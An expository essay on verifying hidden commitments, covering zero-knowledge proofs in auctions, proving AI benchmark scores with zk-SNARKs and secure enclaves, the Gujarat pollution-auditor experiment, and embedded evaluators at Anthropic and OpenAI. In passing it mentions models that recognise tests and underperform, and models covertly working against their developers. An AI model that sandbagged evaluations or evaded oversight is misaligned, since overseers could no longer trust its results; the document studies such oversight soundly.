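The poet Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, so he gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells this story and shows how cryptography can replace the lawyer.

In their scheme, a seller first sends the bidders a commitment to her auction rules, along with a proof that the hidden rules have certain properties, for example that bidders do best by stating their true values. After the bidders state their values, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rules she committed to, without ever having to publish them.

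These are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's simplest example, a seller has a hidden price, here a whole number from 0 to 7. She writes the price in binary, so 6 becomes 110, and commits to each digit separately. For each digit, she picks a secret exponent, raises one base to it if the digit is 0 or another base if the digit is 1, and publishes the result. With toy numbers, the bases could be 2 and 3, and the result would be the remainder after dividing the power by 23.

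Suppose the seller publishes 13 for one digit. Both 2⁷ and 3⁵ leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so the buyer can't tell whether the digit is 0 or 1. With numbers this small, the seller could find both exponents and later claim either digit. But nobody knows a feasible way to find the second exponent when the primes are hundreds of digits long, so she is bound to the digit she chose.

The buyer now says that the item is worth 4 to him. The seller has to show that her price is higher, without revealing that it is 6. The possible prices above 4 are 101, 110 and 111, so she must show that the first digit is 1 and that at least one of the others is too. She can simply reveal the first digit. For the other two she needs a way to prove that she knows an exponent without disclosing it. If the number is 13, the base is 3 and the exponent is 5, the exchange goes like this:

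1. The seller picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 3⁴, which is 12.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 2.
3. The seller computes 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. The powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so she subtracts 11 and sends 3.
4. The buyer checks that 3³ and 12 × 13² leave the same remainder. Both leave 4.

A seller who didn't know the exponent could prepare for only one of the 11 challenges, and with the much larger numbers used in practice, her chance of guessing the right one would be negligible. The buyer still learns nothing about the exponent, because anyone who knew the challenge in advance could have faked the exchange without knowing the exponent, by picking the answer 3 first and working back to the 12.

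To hide which digit is 1, the seller runs this exchange for both digits at once, using two challenges that must add up to the buyer's number. She can fix one challenge in advance and fake that half. The buyer's number then determines the other challenge, which she can answer only if she knows an exponent of 3. The buyer sees two correct answers and can't tell which one she faked.

Canetti and colleagues prove that the method works for any auction rules and any properties the seller wants to demonstrate. The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard and on nobody having enormous computing power, and it has a tiny probability of failing. A quantum computer would break the simple version, but cryptographers have designed alternatives. Users also have to trust the software that does the arithmetic, as they already do when a web browser shows a lock icon.

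A seller who alone knows her cost could therefore bind herself to a reserve price without announcing it, as long as every bidder gets the same commitment. Larkfield could also prove that its hidden test has at least 200 questions or that its threshold is no higher than 10 points. But Canetti and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof is useful only if people agree on the exact statement they want proved. Economists largely agree on that statement for auctions, but outsiders want to know that Larkfield's test would catch a dangerous model, which no calculation on the test file can establish.

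### Sealed bids and deposits

A proof that the seller applied her rules correctly doesn't show that every bid came from a real person. The seller overcharged Ruth in a second-price auction by making up a bid of 99, and online she could invent thousands of bidders. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) try to prevent this with commitments in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*.

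In the first round, each bidder sends the seller a commitment to a bid, and she forwards all the commitments to everyone. In the second round, the bidders reveal their bids. The seller has to choose any fake bid before she sees the real ones, so it works like a reserve price and earns her nothing extra. But she can still decline to reveal a fake bid. An unrevealed bid counts as zero and doesn't stop the auction, because a real bidder may lose his internet connection.

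Suppose one real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2. If the real bidder reveals a bid of 2, she reveals the fake bid and he pays 2. If he reveals a bid of 1, she keeps the fake bid hidden and he pays 1. She earns 1.5 on average.

In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who hides a bid pays a fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, the seller still earns 2 when the bidder's value is 2. When his value is 1, she earns nothing whether she reveals the fake bid, which prevents the sale, or hides it, which incurs a fine equal to his payment. Her average falls back to 1, so she gains nothing from the fake bid.

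Whether some fine is large enough depends on how likely very high values are. If there is a known maximum value, a fine above that maximum always works. For other cases, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a bidder's value is below *x*, and *f*(*x*) the density at *x*. The condition concerns how steeply

φ(*x*) = *x* − (1 − *F*(*x*)) / *f*(*x*)

rises with *x*. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, φ(*x*) = 2*x* − 100, so it rises by 2 for each extra unit of value. It reaches zero at 50, which is the best reserve price. Whenever φ rises by at least 1 per unit, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough.

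If very high values are more likely than that, the seller can gain by controlling what each bidder hears. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024) explain how in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*. The seller doesn't tell Piet that Ruth exists. She asks Ruth to reveal her bid while Piet still thinks the first round is open, then sends Piet a fake commitment based on Ruth's bid. The remedy is for bidders to post their commitments and bids on a channel that everybody can read and nobody can censor, such as a public blockchain. Each bidder also pays a deposit in advance and loses it if they don't reveal their bid.

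| How fast φ must rise per unit of value | Example | Seller forwards the messages | Everyone posts publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Values spread evenly up to a maximum | Credible | Credible |
| At least some amount between 0 and 1 | Chance of a value above *x* falls as 1/*x*² | Cheating can pay, but a large enough fine keeps the gain small | Credible |
| It need not rise at all | Chance of a value above *x* falls as 1/*x* | Not always credible | Not always credible |

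In the middle case, the deposit can be very large. For the 1/*x*² example with ten bidders, the formula in Chitra and colleagues' proof gives 80 times the reserve price.

In the bottom row, no fine may be enough. If the chance of a value above *x* is 1/*x*, an honest seller facing one bidder earns 1 on average at any price. Suppose she submits ten fake bids, the first 100 times the fine and each of the others 100 times the one before. If the real bidder's value is below all ten, she reveals them all, so there is no sale and no fine. Otherwise she reveals those he can beat and hides the rest. Ferreira and Weinberg's proof implies that she earns at least 9.8 on average, however large the fine is. Each fake bid works like a separate price, and she pays fines only in the rare cases where the bidder's value is at least 100 times the fine.

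When the conditions hold, the auction earns the maximum revenue and gives the seller no reason to cheat. Bidders do best by committing to their true values, as long as the others reveal theirs. The auction therefore comes close to the combination of properties that the auction trilemma rules out, but it requires a second round and cryptography.

Larkfield's three digests with different thresholds work like the seller's fake bids, and a deposit could deter them too. A register could take a deposit for each digest and keep it if Larkfield didn't reveal the file by a fixed date. If holding the model back would cost Larkfield 30, then with a deposit of more than 30 per digest, it would lose more by hiding a file than by revealing it. The register would also have to be public, or Larkfield could give the regulator one digest and its contractors another.

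### Proving a benchmark score

A digest fixes the test, but outsiders still have to trust Larkfield's report of the score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) proposed that developers prove their scores. A zk-SNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check but slow to produce. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) judged the method to be orders of magnitude slower than its own, which uses special hardware.

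*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for language models. The auditor first decides how to score the model, and the developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then computes the score and proves that the committed weights produced it, without revealing the weights.

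A proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one graphics processor for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

These times are for a single text of 512 tokens, a few hundred words. A test with 1,000 such texts would need about 36 hours of proving for the larger model. Liang and colleagues estimated the times by timing the main operations separately on artificial data and adding up the results, partly by interpolation, rather than by timing a complete proof. The largest commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters, and many tests of dangerous abilities have the model work through long tasks with tools, so proving those results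 would take far longer.

Earlier researchers tried to prove how a developer had trained a model, which is harder. One system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of 10 million parameters, and training takes many thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving only what the finished model does. They warn that their certificate covers one stated property and shouldn't count as a general guarantee of safety.

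### Running the test on sealed hardware

Schnabl and colleagues run the test inside an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it or interfere. The chip uses its secret key to sign an attestation, a statement of which program it loaded and what that program output.

The auditor and the developer each check that the enclave has loaded the right program. The auditor then sends it the encrypted questions and the developer sends it the encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code.

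Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
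| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the graphics processor and cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Most of this overhead comes from using an ordinary processor, and some graphics processors now have enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but didn't measure it. When they wrote, an enclave couldn't span the several graphics processors that large models need.

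An enclave also requires everyone to trust the company that made it, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. An auditor could run the same test on chips from two manufacturers, so a forger would have to break both, but a thief could then steal the weights by breaking either one. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a manufacturer, so it may suit rivals or governments that don't trust the same one.

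### What else Larkfield would have to prove

Both methods can show that a given model got a given score on a given test. They work best when a computer does all the testing. In Larkfield's laboratory study, an enclave could sign everything the model told the novices, but somebody would still have to watch what the novices did at the bench.

Customers also need to know that the model they use is the one Larkfield tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model answers customers from inside another enclave, which loads only weights whose digest matches the audit record. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score. Proving every reply would take a lot of computation, so Larkfield could instead commit to its replies and prove only those the regulator picks at random. If 5 percent of the replies came from a different model, a check of 100 would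 have an over 99 percent chance of catching at least one.

Elicitation is a much harder problem, because a signed record shows which program ran, not whether a better program would have drawn a stronger performance from the model. Llama scored 51.4 percent on MMLU when compressed and run in the enclave, and 58.9 percent without compression. Its published score, with five worked examples in each prompt, was 66.7 percent. An enclave could accurately certify any of these scores. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have a compressed version tested as an approximation of the full model, but in a test of dangerous abilities, compression can make the model look safer than it is.

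The auditor writes the code that runs in the enclave, so it could take over the elicitation, trying different prompts or further training on weights it never sees. But good elicitation usually requires reading the model's answers and trying again, and the enclave outputs only a single overall score. Letting the auditor read the answers would improve the testing but could expose dangerous material or help somebody copy the model.

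A proof that one test took place can't show that no others did. To show that, Larkfield would have to account for the use of all its computers. Making hidden tests less useful is more practical. If the auditor keeps the questions secret until Larkfield has committed to the model, Larkfield can practise only on similar ones. It could still submit 20 versions of the model and show only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes a signed notice when it starts and another with the score. If both go into a public log, anyone can see when a score is missing, and the regulator can treat that as a bad result.

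Software can only partly ensure that Larkfield acts on the result. The enclave that serves customers could be programmed to run only models with a passing score, just as it rejects weights with the wrong digest. Larkfield could not then release a failed model through that enclave, but it would still have its own copy of the weights and could run the model on any other computer it owned.

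## Who pays the auditor: a randomised experiment in Gujarat

Cryptography can't show what novices did at a laboratory bench, or how hard a team worked to draw out a model's abilities. Larkfield could hire an outside firm to check both. But if Larkfield picks and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to keep Larkfield happy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much this matters in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

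### Auditors who worked for the plants

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside auditor's report every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

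The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. The regulator still considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

At about 50 rupees to the dollar, plants paid an average of $480 for an audit, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as $200. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

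### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. Working with the regulator, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
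- The auditor received a flat $900 per audit from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

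If the colleges picked visits independently, each with a 20 percent chance of a re-check, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89 percent chance of at least one re-check.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the researchers didn't pass the results to the regulator. These checks made it possible for the first time to compare what auditors reported under the old system with what the plants actually emitted.

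### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit and 73 percent as between 75 and 100 percent of it. These reports could have been accurate, since a plant that wants to save money on filters will aim just below the limit, and a regulator under pressure from industry may set the limit where most plants can meet it.

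The colleges' measurements ruled out both explanations. Only 19 percent of their readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because an auditor who invents a figure gains nothing by making it unusually good.

The next table combines eight air and water pollutants.

| | Within the limit, according to the colleges | Within the limit, according to the auditors | Difference |
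|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Some auditors still adjusted their figures. At plants under the new rules, auditors reported 39 percent of dust readings as just below the limit, while 14 percent of the colleges' measurements fell in that range.

If auditors erred only in the plants' favour, then under the old rules they passed about 65 percent of the readings that were really over the limit, and under the new rules about 14 percent. Of the readings that auditors reported as compliant, 66 percent were truly compliant under the old rules and 92 percent under the new ones. In the model of a partly captured institution, the fall from 65 to 14 percent is like raising χ from 0.35 to 0.86. Independent re-checks therefore offer a way to estimate χ.

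Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This counts against the idea that more honest auditors had signed up for the new system, and against the idea that auditors became more honest just because they had more money. The evidence is weaker when the researchers subtract the colleges' readings to allow for real differences between plants. The result for these firms still points the same way, but it could be due to chance.

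### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollutants were 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollutants was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants, but the article shows a clear drop only in water pollutants.

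The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports led plants to pollute less where the regulator was known to act on them. Sponsors of overdue trials had no such reason to comply, because the FDA had not used its power to fine them.

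Roughly 30 percent of plants submitted no report each year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants. This is selective disclosure again, and better auditors can't correct for missing reports.

### Which change mattered

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

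When pay for accuracy began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but it started everywhere at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after the colleges had re-checked their work there.

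Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency, and re-checks have to outweigh that gain. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

Their cost estimates suggest that the bonus wasn't enough by itself either. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per audit than inventing the readings. In the second year, an auditor in the most accurate half would have kept $1,050 − $520 = $530, before other costs, while one who invented every reading and finished in the bottom quarter would have kept $700. If auditors were thinking about money, they must also have expected false reports to lose them future work. The regulator could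 strike them off, or they might get no more plants under the new system.

The experiment also lasted only two years. With more time, auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that re-checked them.

### Gujarat after the experiment

The regulator adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012. The first two took effect in January 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors. But by 2019 nobody was re-checking readings on site, and officials were still reviewing the reports themselves. Two other states considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them.

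The missing re-checks make it hard to tell how well the reform has worked. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Some of the auditors' air readings also differed from those of official inspections or continuous monitors. CAG doesn't say whether the auditors' readings were higher or lower, so the differences aren't evidence that auditors were favouring the plants again. The reform also covered the whole state, so there is no comparison group like the one in the experiment.

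India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the law blog Law and Other Things, says that the rules provide for random selection of auditors but don't require anyone to publish the audits, and that an official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that companies may still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the government has left payment to later guidelines.

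### Could a regulator re-check an AI evaluation?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence on how to choose and pay AI auditors. Payment is the easiest part of the experiment to copy, since a regulator could charge every developer a fee and pay the assessors itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment not depend on the results and that auditors face limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. But a fixed fee isn't enough if Larkfield still decides who gets next year's contract, because an assessor who wants that contract has a reason to be lenient.

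Random assignment requires a large pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so an auditor who favoured a plant was unlikely to be assigned to it again soon. If only three firms were able to assess Larkfield's models, each would have a one in three chance of being assigned to Larkfield next time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that AI auditors may come from a narrow group, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts own shares in the developers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appoints private auditors, but also delays and possibly less access to sensitive evidence.

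Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where this learning takes a lot of time, such as financial auditing. Longer assignments would probably be sensible for AI, but they would also give the assessor and developer more time to become friendly.

The largest difference is in how much honest measurements vary. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same technology and standard procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings suggested that the auditors were misreporting. An AI model's score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities, so two honest teams can get quite different results. Suppose that honest teams' scores for the same model typically differ by 10 points (one standard deviation), and that one assessor shades its scores by 5 points in the developer's favour. A single re-check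 would provide almost no evidence of this bias. After *n* re-checks, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√*n*, so it takes 16 re-checks before a 5-point bias is twice the standard error. If the assessor tests four models a year, the regulator needs four years to reach 16 by re-checking every model, or 20 years by re-checking one in five. By comparison, Duflo and colleagues had more than 1,100 pairs of readings.

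In one way, an AI model is easier to re-check than a chimney. Emissions vary from day to day, and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. A model's weights don't change, so a second team can test the same model months later, though a model that recognises tests could still underperform for both teams. If the first team records every prompt and every round of extra training, the second can also repeat a random sample of that work, which would expose invented results.

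The second team has to use its own methods to expose weak elicitation, because repeating the first team's tests would only reproduce it. If the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the regulator knows the ability is there. But the regulator still can't tell whether the first team was lenient or just less skilled, and a bonus based on matching scores would pay both teams well if they both tested weakly.

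## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A second team that tests Larkfield's model months later can't see how many studies Larkfield ran or how much effort its staff put into elicitation, but an outside assessor working in Larkfield's offices during the testing might. An assessor who works inside a developer this way, with access close to an employee's, is called an embedded evaluator. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in outside assessors, on very different terms.

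### From two pledges to signed agreements

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose well before the final version of a model existed, so Apollo thinks tests of a final version couldn't have caught it.

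On September 12, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic as the first step in his plan for slowing the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. The accord asks for less than the two pledges, since a company could arrange such assessments without giving anyone employee-like access.

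The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text of an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR (2026) could publish it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control in the autumn over what outside reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. Some of those secrets, however, also matter for judging how dangerous a model is. On October 14, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

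### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

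The six can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other developers. It says that when an assessment requires the architecture, it will generally try to share it after an internal review.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. In return, METR's six-person team has accepted binding agreements and works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

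That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. In the auctions, bidders who compared what they had seen could rule out explanations that each would have accepted alone. METR staff who know different parts of Anthropic can't freely compare what they know.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

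The tier affects what outsiders can conclude if a review never appears. If Larkfield's biology reviewer can publish freely, a missing review probably means the work isn't finished, but if the reviewer needs permission, Larkfield may have refused it.

Anthropic had already announced another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" so that they could follow training decisions and check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. The companies were still working out the details. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage,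 with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has other business with the firm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

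| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) | One training run, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
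| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo will look for evidence of subversion during training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. It will also examine whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI will let Apollo question versions of a model saved during training and see relevant code, data and training results. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

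OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such conditions an essential part of the agreement.

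Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

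Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's staff.

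### The argument over Altman's promise

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to interview employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

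OpenAI answers that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, says evaluators get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

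Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. None of the four pilots is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises OpenAI's control over evaluators' staff and interviews. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The article points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

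Critics have the better argument about the promise of employee-like access, because an employee wouldn't normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague about work. OpenAI has a stronger case under the accord, since the pilots are independent assessments of at least some of its safety controls. The pilots could also lead to something closer to the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details.

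### The dismissed researchers and the chance of a leak

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether that justified dismissing them, but thinks the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

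All three say that the terms of the new pilots make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have just lost their jobs, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but they know how OpenAI's staff shared information with outsiders.

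Whether employees feel free to speak has a large effect on the chance of detection. In the earlier reputation example, weak elicitation brought Larkfield a gain of 10, and discovery would have cost it 45 in total. Suppose that several employees know about the weak elicitation and that each independently decides whether to tell the embedded evaluator. With *k* such employees, each speaking with probability *p*, the evaluator hears about it with probability

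1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

| Informed employees who can talk to the evaluator | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that the evaluator hears | Larkfield's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 28.9 |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 2.2 |

If all 20 can talk and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, Larkfield is much better off testing properly. Larkfield could weaken this deterrent by making employees too frightened to speak as readily, or by restricting interviews to an approved list. With five people on the list, each with the same 5 percent chance of speaking, the expected loss from weak elicitation is barely more than the gain. If Larkfield listed only people who knew nothing about the weak elicitation, the evaluator wouldn't learn about it from interviews.

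The table assumes the evaluator can publish whatever she hears. Suppose Larkfield refuses to attest to any damaging statement and she can independently confirm only half of them. The expected loss then halves to 14.4 in the top row and 5.1 in the third, which is too little to deter weak elicitation. A refusal that she is free to report would still do Larkfield some harm, so these figures overstate the drop in expected loss.

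An approved list also makes it easier for the employer to work out who talked. The private interviews METR proposes would help prevent this. California's whistleblower rules may not protect an employee who confides in an embedded evaluator, because the evaluator isn't a public authority.

### What an embedded evaluator can observe

If Larkfield departed from its procedure, it would also have to hide that from an embedded evaluator, who sees much more than a customer or a regulator does. The agreements differ in how much of each of Larkfield's four promises the evaluator could check.

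| Promise | METR inside Anthropic | Evaluators inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run the announced test | Can look for records of tests, including unreported ones | Transluce sees selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs |
| Elicit fully | Can ask the testers what they tried | METR can run its own elicitation experiments on one training run |
| Report the result | Can compare public reports with internal records | Can make such comparisons only within the agreed scope |
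| Act on the result | Can examine practices and incidents | No pilot has the job of checking OpenAI's commitments in general |

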